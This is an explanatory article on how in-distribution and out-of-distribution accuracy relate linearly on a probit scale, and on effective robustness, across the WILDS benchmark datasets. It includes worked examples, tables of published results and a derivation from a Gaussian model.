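# Accuracy on the Line and the Effective Robustness of Pretrained Models on the WILDS Datasets

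## What do accuracy on the line and effective robustness mean?

Suppose a researcher trains many different models for the same task, then plots each model's accuracy on data from a new source against its accuracy on data like its training data. On a suitable scale, the points often fall close to a straight line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on the new data exceeds what the line predicts. Both ideas come mostly from research on image classifiers. They matter in practice because someone who wants to use a model in a new hospital or country usually has test data from the old places and few or no labels from the new one.

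### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels in a training set. A large model can memorise those examples, so researchers hold back some labelled data from the same source and measure accuracy on it. This in-distribution (ID) accuracy is evidence only about data of the same kind. If the training images came from three hospitals, ID accuracy describes performance at those three hospitals. Accuracy at a fourth hospital, which contributed no training data, is an out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and it is usually lower.

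Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, put this in terms of domains, where a domain is one source of data such as a hospital, a camera or a country. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$ over inputs and labels, and the training data mix the domains in certain proportions:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d.$$

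A distribution shift is then a change in the proportions $q_d$. In domain generalization, the test domains have weight zero in training, as with the fourth hospital. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training, but some are rare, and researchers usually care most about the model's score on its worst domain.

### The WILDS benchmark

WILDS is a public collection of ten datasets with shifts of these kinds, each with a fixed split into training and test data and a fixed evaluation metric. Koh and colleagues built it because much of the earlier work relied on artificial shifts, such as recoloured digits or added noise, and robustness to those may not carry over to real changes in place and time.

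| Dataset | Task | What changes at test time | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap photo | New cameras | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in a patch of tissue | New hospital | Accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell image shows | New experimental batches | Accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict 128 laboratory test results for a molecule | New molecular scaffolds (structural families) | Average precision |
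| GlobalWheat | Find the wheat heads in a field photo | New countries | Detection accuracy, averaged over imaging sessions |
| CivilComments | Flag toxic online comments | Focus on comments that mention particular demographic groups | Accuracy for the worst group |
| FMoW | Classify land use from a satellite image | Later years, with attention to each region | Worst-region accuracy |
| PovertyMap | Estimate household wealth from a satellite image | New countries | Correlation with surveys, urban or rural, whichever is lower |
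| Amazon | Predict the star rating of a product review | New reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
| Py150 | Complete Python code | New code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names |

Koh and colleagues trained a standard model on each dataset and found a drop in performance every time. On the nine datasets with percentage scores, the drop ranged from 7.2 points for the molecules to 36.2 for the toxic comments. The researchers had excluded candidate shifts that did little harm, including several in Amazon and Yelp reviews, so WILDS is good for studying harmful shifts but not for estimating how often a change of domain is harmful. Version 2.0 later added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets but kept the labelled data and scores unchanged, so results from before and after it are comparable.

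### FMoW, iWildCam and Camelyon17

Three of the ten datasets carry nearly all the evidence about the line, and their details turn out to matter.

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) has satellite images in 62 categories of building or land use. The 76,863 training images date from 2002 to 2013. The ID test set has 11,327 images from the same years but other locations, and the OOD test set has 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Each image belongs to one of five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe, Oceania), and the standard score is worst-region accuracy, the accuracy in the region where the model does worst. Koh and colleagues' standard model fell from 59.7% to 53.0% in average accuracy between the ID and OOD test sets, but from 58.3% to 32.3% in worst-region accuracy. The larger drop comes from Africa, which was one of the model's two easiest regions on the older images, at 69.1%, and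 by far its hardest on the newer ones, at 32.3%.

iWildCam has 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a burst of pictures when something warm passes or moves. There are 182 classes, one of which is "empty". The training set has 129,809 photos from 243 cameras. The ID test set has 8,154 photos from those same cameras on different days, and the OOD test set has 42,791 photos from 48 cameras that are absent from training. Backgrounds, lighting and the local mix of animals all differ from camera to camera.

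The standard score here is macro F1. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (for ocelots, the share of the model's "ocelot" answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual ocelots that it finds). Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. About 34% of the photos are empty, so a program that always answered "empty" would have an accuracy of about 34% but a macro F1 below 1%. In the WILDS results, the standard model lost only about 4 points of accuracy from the ID to the OOD test set (75.7% to 71.6%), but 16 points of macro F1 (47.0 to 31.0).

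Camelyon17 consists of 96-by-96-pixel patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes. The model must decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour tissue. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, ten from each. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, a fourth supplies a validation set for tuning, and the fifth supplies the 85,054 patches of the OOD test set. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth because its patches looked the most different. Half the patches in every split contain tumour, so accuracy is a sensible metric and random guessing scores 50%.

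Camelyon17 has no ID test set. Koh and colleagues provide only an ID validation set, with 33,560 patches from the same 30 slides as the training data, because they saw no realistic situation in which someone would have labels for a random part of a slide but not for the rest. ID accuracy on Camelyon17 therefore means accuracy on new patches from the training slides. The standard model averaged 93.2% on this set and 70.3% OOD, at the fifth hospital. Over ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point (the "seed"), OOD accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Because of this variation, the maintainers advise against developing a method on this dataset alone in WILDS's *Get started* guide.

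### The scatter plot and the probit scale

A single model's ID and OOD scores are not enough to tell what is typical. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a large and deliberately varied set of models on the same ID data, changing the architecture, settings, amount of training data, length of training and seed. They tested every model on an ID and an OOD test set, then drew a scatter plot with one point per model, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. Their testbed covered several datasets besides WILDS and included more than 3,000 trained models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to large neural networks.

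On such a plot, a model on the diagonal $y = x$ would lose no accuracy from the change of domain. The line that best fits the points generally runs below the diagonal. Miller and colleagues found a fitted line of this kind on FMoW and iWildCam, among other datasets.

The axes are not in ordinary percentages. Accuracy stops at 0 and 1, and a straight line does not, so a straight line in raw accuracy can hold only over a limited range. Miller and colleagues pass each accuracy through the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ of the standard normal (bell-curve) distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, and as accuracy approaches 100% the transformed value grows without limit. The scale stretches the ends. Going from 50% to 55% is a step of about 0.13 on the probit scale, while going from 94% to 99% is a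 step of about 0.77, although both are gains of five points. That fits the intuition that removing five of the last six errors in a hundred is the harder job. On this scale the finding reads

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + b,$$

with a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$ that depend on the dataset and its shift. Some papers use the logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which has nearly the same shape, and Miller and colleagues report that either scaling makes the trends considerably more precise than raw accuracy does. The score need not be accuracy, either. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, work with macro F1 on iWildCam.

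How well the line fits is usually summed up by $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is model $i$'s OOD accuracy on the probit scale, $\hat{y}_i$ is the line's value for that model and $\bar{y}$ is the mean over all models. A value of 1 puts every point exactly on the line. A value of 0 means that the line predicts no better than the mean. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photos in 1,000 classes, Miller and colleagues obtained an $R^2$ of 0.996 on ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected later by the same recipe.

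$R^2$ depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread as well as on how far the models fall from the line. Suppose the deviations from the line have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the probit scale. If the models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale, $R^2$ is 0.96. If we keep only a group of similar models, with a standard deviation of 0.15, $R^2$ falls to 0.56, even though the deviations from the line are just as large. An $R^2$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models went into it.

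### Effective robustness

A model with higher OOD accuracy than another may simply be more accurate on all data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point ahead on the shifted data, but ranking by OOD accuracy alone hides that its accuracy fell by 14 points and the first model's by only 5.

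Their remedy is to compare each model with the line. Let $\beta(x)$ be the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)).$$

With a probit scale, $\beta(x) = \Phi(a\,\Phi^{-1}(x) + b)$, which transforms the ID accuracy, applies the line, and transforms back. Taori and colleagues used the logit instead. The subtraction that gives effective robustness is done in ordinary percentage points. Taori and colleagues fitted $\beta$ only to standard models, meaning models trained on the usual ImageNet training set without extra data or any technique meant to improve robustness. On WILDS, the counterpart is the baseline line, fitted to models trained only on the ID training set.

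Suppose, as an invented example, that the baseline line has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.3 on the probit scale. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a probit value of 0.8416. The line maps this to $0.9 \times 0.8416 - 0.3 = 0.4575$, so the predicted OOD accuracy is $\Phi(0.4575)$, or 67.6%. A model with 88% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.1750, which the line maps to 0.7575, so its predicted OOD accuracy is 77.6%.

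| Invented model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy the line predicts | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 67.6% | 74.0% | 6.4 points |
| C | 88% | 77.6% | 77.6% | 0 |

Model B has 6.4 points of effective robustness. It is as accurate in the new domain as an ordinary model with an ID accuracy of about 85.3%. Model C has no effective robustness, but it is the most accurate of the three in the new domain, so it is the best one to deploy there. B is more interesting to a researcher, because ordinary gains in accuracy do not lift a model above the line. Whatever lifted B might do the same for a stronger model.

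The raw gap between ID and OOD accuracy does not measure effective robustness, because on this line the gap shrinks as ID accuracy rises. Model A loses 12.4 points in the new domain and model C loses 10.4, so C can look more robust, but both lie exactly on the line and have zero effective robustness. At 95% ID accuracy, the line predicts 88.1% OOD accuracy, a gap of 6.9 points.

A technique can also raise effective robustness while making a model worse. For this reason, Taori and colleagues define relative robustness, which is a model's OOD accuracy with a technique minus its OOD accuracy without it. One of their test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, counts a model as correct only if it correctly classifies every frame in a run of nearly identical video frames. Models trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test set. Among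 models with the common ResNet-50 architecture, the training's average relative robustness was −8.5 points. The training lowered accuracy on the hard frames, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary frames so much that the models were still above the line. Taori and colleagues count a technique as useful only if both quantities are positive.

There is some reason to treat the diagonal as the target for ImageNetV2, because Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on the old and new test sets. The case is weaker for WILDS, because one set of domains may just be harder than the other. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which grows more densely in some regions, making the heads harder for any model to pick out. To see how much of a drop comes from the shift, they also trained some models on a mixture of old and new domains. On FMoW, this raised worst-region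 accuracy on the later images from 32.3% to 48.6% with the same amount of training data. So most of the fall from 58.3% on the ID test set comes from the shift, but even a model trained on recent images does not get back to 58.3%. Effective robustness partly avoids this problem, because the baseline models are tested on the same harder set.

Other papers also correct for ID accuracy, in different ways. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that applies gradually stronger changes to images, found that larger models lost less accuracy. After statistically removing the effect of ID accuracy, it concluded that the gain came from better ID accuracy, not from the extra parameters. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) likewise regresses out the in-domain performance of language models before testing whether success on one OOD test correlates with success on another.

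### Pretraining and the ways to use a pretrained model

The discussion so far assumes that models learn only from the task's own training set. In practice, many models are pretrained, meaning they are first trained on a large separate dataset and so start the task with useful weights. ImageNet is the traditional pretraining dataset for images, while newer models learn from hundreds of millions of images with captions. The standard WILDS models for FMoW and iWildCam are pretrained on ImageNet, so they are not baseline models in the sense above. The standard Camelyon17 model starts from random weights.

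Fine-tuning continues training on the task's own data and updates all the weights. This can produce a much better model than training from scratch, particularly when the task has few labels. But the model may overwrite some of what it learned in pretraining and learn patterns specific to the ID domains.

A linear probe trains far fewer weights. The pretrained network stays frozen and turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and only a linear classifier on top of them is trained on the task's data. With 2,048 features and the 62 categories of FMoW, the classifier has about 127,000 weights, compared with more than 20 million in a network such as ResNet-50.

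Zero-shot classification uses no training data from the task. CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned to match images with their captions. To classify a satellite image, one can write a short description of each category ("a satellite photo of a shopping mall") and choose the best match. On variants of ImageNet with natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models lie above the line of standard ImageNet models, as *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms.

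Pretraining also makes "in-distribution" (ID) ambiguous. A zero-shot model has no ID training set for the task, and a fine-tuned model has learned from two sources. Miller and colleagues always use ID to refer to the task's own training domains, regardless of what other data a model was trained on.

The convention affects which models appear robust, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They trained 36 models on ImageNet and 13 on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos from the web, and tested all of them on ImageNetV2. With ImageNet as the ID test set, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line. With held-out YFCC photos as the ID test set, the ImageNet models appeared more robust instead. This happens because a model trained on other data tends to score low on the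 chosen ID test set, which lowers its predicted accuracy and makes the prediction easy to exceed.

Shi and colleagues proposed predicting OOD accuracy from both ID test sets at once, by fitting a plane instead of a line. In a related comparison on a replica of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, this cut the average effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models from 3.91 points to 0.56. Research on WILDS mostly still uses a single ID test set. Positive effective robustness on FMoW therefore means that a pretrained model does better on the later images than baseline models with the same score on the earlier ones. It doesn't show whether pretraining taught the model something general or just included images closer to the new domain.

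## On which WILDS datasets do the two accuracies follow a line?

ID and OOD accuracy follow a tight line on FMoW and a looser one on iWildCam. They also seem to follow a tight line on RxRx1, a dataset of cell images, though the evidence there comes largely from weak models. On Camelyon17, they don't follow a clear line. There is little or no direct evidence for the other six datasets. Most of what follows comes from two large experiments that largely agree about WILDS, though their conclusions sound opposed.

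### The models behind the plots

Miller and colleagues' collection of models includes both neural networks and older methods that work directly on pixel values. Among the older methods, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new image the label of the training images closest to it, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the pixels. The others are logistic regression, support vector machines and random features (a linear classifier on top of randomly chosen image features). The neural networks range from the early AlexNet to much deeper designs such as ResNet and DenseNet. Some are trained from random weights and others are pretrained on ImageNet.

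Miller and colleagues trained 592 models on FMoW, 197 on iWildCam and 461 on Camelyon17, counting every variation. Their main plots show single training runs, not averages over seeds. Each score has a 95% confidence interval that reflects the limited number of test images. These intervals are tiny on FMoW and wide on iWildCam.

### The FMoW line

The main FMoW fit covers 162 models and has an $R^2$ of 0.984. The line leaves 1.6% of the variance unexplained, so a typical model's distance from it is about an eighth of the spread among the models ($\sqrt{0.016} \approx 0.13$).

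Miller and colleagues checked that the result did not depend on the choice of OOD score. They plotted four OOD scores against average accuracy on the 2002–2013 images. The four scores were average and worst-region accuracy on the OOD validation set (19,915 images from 2013 to 2016) and on the OOD test set (2016 to 2018). The $R^2$ was at least 0.98 for all four. They left out models with less than 10% accuracy, whose scores would have added noise.

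The linear fits for the worst region are more surprising. Accuracy drops steeply in Africa, but a model's accuracy on older images from the whole world still predicts its accuracy in the worst region fairly precisely.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, published the slope and intercept of a similar fit. They reused Miller and colleagues' trained models, so their $R^2$ of 0.998 is a second analysis of the same experiment and not a replication. By their count the FMoW collection has 161 models, of which 37 had ImageNet pretraining and 2 were CLIP models. Their line for FMoW is

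$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx 0.952\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) - 0.163.$$

This gives an OOD accuracy of 25.4% for a model with 30% ID accuracy and 53.1% for one with 60%. The standard WILDS model, with 59.7% ID accuracy, should get 52.8% on the later images, and Koh and colleagues measured 53.0%.

### What moves a model along the FMoW line

The 162 models differ in many ways at once. To see what each kind of change does, Miller and colleagues varied one thing at a time within three families of models. They chose random forests for the low end of the accuracy range, random features for the middle and ResNets for the high end, and compared the results with the line from the main experiment.

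They first varied the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. The forests had between 10 and 200 trees, with a maximum depth between 1 and 20. The random-feature models had between 1 and 256 features, and their penalties on large weights varied widely. The ResNets had between 18 and 101 layers, and their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, ranged from 0.00001 to 10. Many of these settings were deliberately bad, to test whether the line continues below the accuracies of well-tuned models.

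To vary training time, they trained each ResNet for 70 passes through the data and tested it after every pass. To vary training-set size, they drew random subsets of 1,000 to 50,000 training images and trained all three families on each.

In every test, the models moved along the line. The $R^2$ was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for worst-region accuracy. The lower figure is probably due partly to noise, since worst-region accuracy is measured on images from only one region.

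So a ResNet stopped early does about as well on the later images as a fully trained but weaker model with the same ID accuracy. When extra training data improves accuracy on the older images, accuracy on the later ones improves by the amount expected from the line. This conclusion covers only extra data of the same kind, because a random subset of the FMoW training set has the same mix of regions and years as the whole. The experiment did not test adding images from new years or more images from Africa.

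Miller and colleagues also conjecture that, on shifts such as FMoW's, the line predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point for any model trained in the ordinary way, by minimising average error on the ID training set. This is a stricter claim than a high $R^2$, and they describe their experiments as evidence for it, not proof.

Accuracy on the Line also shows that the two accuracies cannot follow a line for every possible model. Suppose a model with 60% ID and 53.1% OOD accuracy on FMoW ignores the image half of the time and guesses among the 62 categories instead. Its ID accuracy falls to 30.8% and its OOD accuracy to 27.4%, which is 1.3 points above the 26.1% that the line predicts. This happens because mixing in random guesses moves the two accuracies along a straight line on the ordinary percentage scale, and that line becomes a curve on the probit scale. In 2021, the researchers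 knew of no other model that departed much from these lines without extra training data.

### The looser lines on iWildCam

On iWildCam, Miller and colleagues fit separate lines for networks pretrained on ImageNet and networks trained from random weights, because the two groups follow different trends. They trained ten architectures both ways, with four learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. The $R^2$ was 0.881 for 66 pretrained models and 0.536 for 63 models trained from scratch. A typical model's distance from its line is therefore about a third of the spread among the pretrained models and about two thirds of the spread among the others. The association among models trained from scratch is real, but it is too loose to tell apart two models with similar scores.

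Some of that scatter comes from the score itself, because many species have ten or fewer photos in the test set and a handful of photos can shift a model's macro F1. In a version of the experiment with weight decay set to zero, every model's confidence interval crossed the line, except that of an AlexNet trained from scratch, which was slightly below. This result is compatible with a tight underlying line and noisy measurements, but it is weak evidence for one. Miller and colleagues computed the intervals with a rule of thumb that may make them too wide, and wide intervals can cross the line even when the models don't follow it closely.

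They also checked whether labelling errors explain the scatter. Annotators label a whole burst of photos at once, so a frame can be labelled with an animal that has already left. For testing, the researchers kept only the frames labelled as empty and those in which a separate detector was at least 95% confident that it had found an animal. This raised $R^2$ by only one or two hundredths, so these errors explain little of the scatter.

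Baek and colleagues fitted one line to both groups of iWildCam models and obtained an $R^2$ of 0.738. They used plain accuracy, not macro F1, so this number is not strictly comparable with the other two. The result also depends on how the benchmark's designers split the photos. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker trend with an older split, in which near-identical frames appear in both the training set and the ID test set.

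### A broader test with fine-tuned networks

The line might be specific to the few datasets that Miller and colleagues chose. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) examined this on a larger scale in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuning more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the augmentation (random distortions of the training images) and the amount of training data, using either all of it or only 100 or 10 images per class. In some runs they updated every weight, and in others only the final layer.

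They tested each network on held-out images from its own training dataset and on other datasets with the same classes. This gave 172 pairs of an ID and an OOD dataset, which form ten tasks. The scatter plots for these pairs show four patterns:

- OOD accuracy rises steadily with ID accuracy, as on FMoW.
- The points form a vertical line. The networks have almost equal ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, but very different OOD accuracy. This situation is known as underspecification, because the training data do not determine how the network will behave elsewhere.
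- The points form a horizontal line near zero. Every network fails in the new domain, whatever its ID accuracy.
- The points form a cloud with no trend.

No pair showed a falling trend, in which better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy. The pattern depends mainly on the task. OfficeHome and DomainNet, which contain images of everyday objects in different visual styles, show a rising trend for almost every pair. SVIRO, a set of computer-generated images of car back seats, almost always shows a vertical line.

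Wenzel and colleagues conclude that a clear rising trend is not typical, but how typical it looks depends on how one counts the dataset pairs. SVIRO accounts for 90 of the 172 pairs because it covers ten car models and each is tested against every other. WILDS contributes four pairs. Miller and colleagues had already said explicitly that some shifts, including Camelyon17, do not produce a line.

On the four WILDS datasets, the two groups agree wherever both have results. Wenzel and colleagues describe the plots for FMoW, iWildCam and RxRx1 as clear functional relationships, and the one for Camelyon17 as underspecified. They judged this from the plots and do not report an $R^2$ for each dataset, and a functional relationship can be a curve as well as a line. All of their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the plots also contain no line that could serve as the baseline for effective robustness.

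Their published mean ID and OOD test errors for each architecture allow a rough numerical check. Ranking the nine architectures by each error gives a rank correlation (1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated) of 1.00 on RxRx1, 0.98 on FMoW and 0.68 on iWildCam. On FMoW, only DenseNet and EfficientNetV2 swap places. On iWildCam, the gMLP architecture ranks last on familiar cameras and fourth on new ones. But the same calculation gives 0.82 on Camelyon17, where the individual networks form a vertical line, so the averages can have a high rank correlation even when ID accuracy does not predict OOD accuracy for individual networks.

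Terra Incognita, another task in the study, also consists of camera-trap photos, but its plots show either a horizontal line or a cloud. The error rate of DeiT, one of the better architectures, rose from 12.7% to 66.1% in new locations, compared with a rise from 27.5% to 28.9% on iWildCam. A plausible reason is that each Terra Incognita network was trained on photos from a single location, while the iWildCam networks were trained on photos from 243 cameras and had less chance to rely on any one background. If so, the kind of image does not determine whether a line appears, and a result from iWildCam may not apply to a small project with one or two cameras.

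### The datasets with little or no evidence

The RxRx1 networks in Wenzel and colleagues' study have low accuracy. The best architecture, Swin, averaged 12.5% on ID images and 9.5% on new experimental batches. That is far above chance for 1,139 classes, but it doesn't show whether the trend continues among good models. Baek and colleagues trained another 36 models on RxRx1, with different architectures, weight decays and training algorithms, and also reported a strong correlation. Results from two groups therefore support a linear trend on RxRx1, but in much less detail than for FMoW.

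For Amazon (review ratings) and CivilComments (toxicity labels), the nearest recent work is *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained and publicly released 39 models on Amazon, 30 on CivilComments, and 90 on each of the four datasets above. They wanted to compare methods that predict OOD accuracy without OOD labels, so they did not test whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy.

One of their results is still a useful hint. Their "Agreement" method forecasts accuracy from how often models give the same answers, and Baek and colleagues had found that agreement between models tends to follow a line on the same datasets where accuracy does. The rank correlation between the method's forecasts and actual accuracy was 0.98 on RxRx1, 0.86 on FMoW, 0.82 on CivilComments, 0.81 on Amazon, 0.51 on iWildCam and −0.64 on Camelyon17. The two text datasets, CivilComments and Amazon, are therefore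 closer to FMoW than to Camelyon17. A direct test would take little work, since the trained models already exist.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) compares Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty about a network's weights, on six WILDS datasets, including PovertyMap. It tests how those methods perform under a shift, not whether many ordinary models fall on one line. PovertyMap would also need a different scale, because its score is a correlation, which can be negative, and the probit transform accepts only numbers between 0 and 1. The scores for GlobalWheat, OGB-MolPCBA and Py150 lie in that range.

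In the table, "none found" means that no comparison of ID and OOD scores across many models was found, though one may exist.

| Dataset | Who compared ID and OOD scores across many models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Miller and colleagues; Baek and colleagues, with the same models; Wenzel and colleagues | Tight line, $R^2$ of 0.984 over 162 models; clear relationship among fine-tuned networks |
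| iWildCam | The same three groups | Looser lines, $R^2$ of 0.881 over 66 pretrained models and 0.536 over 63 trained from scratch; clear relationship among fine-tuned networks |
| RxRx1 | Wenzel and colleagues; Baek and colleagues, with 36 new models | Clear relationship, at low accuracy in the larger study |
| Camelyon17 | The same three groups as for FMoW | No usable line, $R^2$ of about 0.4 in Miller and colleagues' main plot and 0.263 in Baek and colleagues' |
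| Amazon | None found; Yu and colleagues tested only label-free forecasts, on 39 models | Unknown, with an indirect hint of a trend |
| CivilComments | None found; Yu and colleagues tested only label-free forecasts, on 30 models | Unknown, with an indirect hint of a trend |
| PovertyMap | None found; *Beyond Deep Ensembles* compares Bayesian methods | Unknown |
| Py150 | None found | Unknown |
| GlobalWheat | None found | Unknown |
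| OGB-MolPCBA | None found | Unknown |

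## Why would a line appear, and what should break it?

The usual theory of distribution shift limits how far a classifier's accuracy can move, but it does not predict a line. A typical result has the form

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D'),$$

where $D$ is the ID distribution, $D'$ is the OOD distribution and $d$ is a distance between them. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ assign to any single event. "The classifier is right" is an event, so its probability can't change by more than this distance.

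If the distance is 0.3, the bound allows a model with 60% ID accuracy to have any OOD accuracy from 30% to 90%. On the scatter plot, models may lie anywhere in a band around the diagonal. The bound determines OOD accuracy precisely only when the distance is tiny, and then the two accuracies are almost equal. Miller and colleagues observed OOD accuracy that was easy to predict but clearly lower than ID accuracy, which such bounds do not explain.

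Theorists still mostly work with bounds of this kind, as Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026) note in *Beyond Discrepancy*. The bounds are loose partly because they must hold for every classifier, including ones that no training method would produce. Explaining the line requires further assumptions, either about the data or about what trained models have in common.

### Hard images and skilled models

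*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht et al., 2018) suggests that a test set is a mixture of easy and hard images, and that a new test set has the same two kinds in different proportions. If models' accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of their accuracy on the easy ones, their overall accuracies on the two test sets are also linearly related. This gives a line in raw percentages, but real models fit a line better on the probit scale.

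The same group later replaced the two kinds of image with a continuous scale of difficulty. Suppose that the difficulty $h$ of an image follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$, and that a model with skill $s$ classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s - h)$. Averaging over images gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{s - m}{\sqrt{1 + v^2}}.$$

On the probit scale, accuracy on each test set is therefore a linear function of skill, so the two accuracies are linearly related. If the new images are harder on average, the line has a negative intercept, as on FMoW.

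This account is easy to understand, but it assumes most of what it explains, because it describes each model with a single number. Miller and colleagues add that it's unclear what "difficulty" corresponds to in real images and that the account doesn't predict which shifts will produce a line.

### The Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues therefore built a model that specifies the data themselves. There are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, each with probability one half. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, which equals $y\mu$ plus random noise, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector. The noise is isotropic, meaning that it has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The OOD data have the same form with a new mean vector and a new noise level:

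$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

The number $\alpha$ scales the separation between the classes, and $\gamma$ changes the amount of noise. The vector $\Delta$ has length 1 and points in a random direction, and $\beta$ sets how far the data move in that direction. Each classifier is linear and predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ is its weight vector.

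Theorem 1 of *Accuracy on the Line* covers any such classifier whose weights do not depend on $\Delta$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D)\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The two accuracies lie close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$ on the probit scale, and the possible deviation from this line shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The proof has three steps.

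1. The classifier is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. This quantity follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|$, so the ID accuracy is $\Phi\!\left(\theta^\top\mu / (\sigma\|\theta\|)\right)$. The probit transform removes the $\Phi$, which is why this scale suits the problem.
2. The same formula holds OOD with $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$. Substituting their definitions gives
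$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$
3. The last term is the distance from the line. It depends on the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\Delta$. In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, and the probability that this cosine exceeds $z$ in size is at most $2e^{-dz^2/2}$. Setting that probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $z$ gives the theorem.

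Suppose $\alpha = 0.7$, $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 100{,}000$, with $\mu$ long enough for a classifier to reach 90% ID accuracy. The probit value of 90% is 1.2816, and multiplying it by the slope of 0.7 gives 0.897, so the line predicts an OOD accuracy of $\Phi(0.897)$, or 81.5%. With 95% probability, the classifier deviates from the line by at most 0.0043 on the probit scale, or about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. For the bound to hold for $N$ classifiers at once, $\ln(2/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(2N/\delta)$. For the 162 classifiers in the FMoW fit, this raises the bound only to 0.0066.

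Miller and colleagues used a $\mu$ of length 1 and much less noise in their own simulation, $\sigma = 10^{-1.5} \approx 0.03$. The random shift then matters about 32 times as much, and the bound for one classifier is 0.136, which allows OOD accuracies from 77.7% to 84.9% at 90% ID accuracy. The trained linear classifiers agreed well with the predicted line, as did nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which the theorem does not cover.

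The model has two classes, while FMoW has 62. Its line always passes through 50% ID and 50% OOD accuracy, but the fitted FMoW line is at 43.5% OOD accuracy when ID accuracy is 50%.

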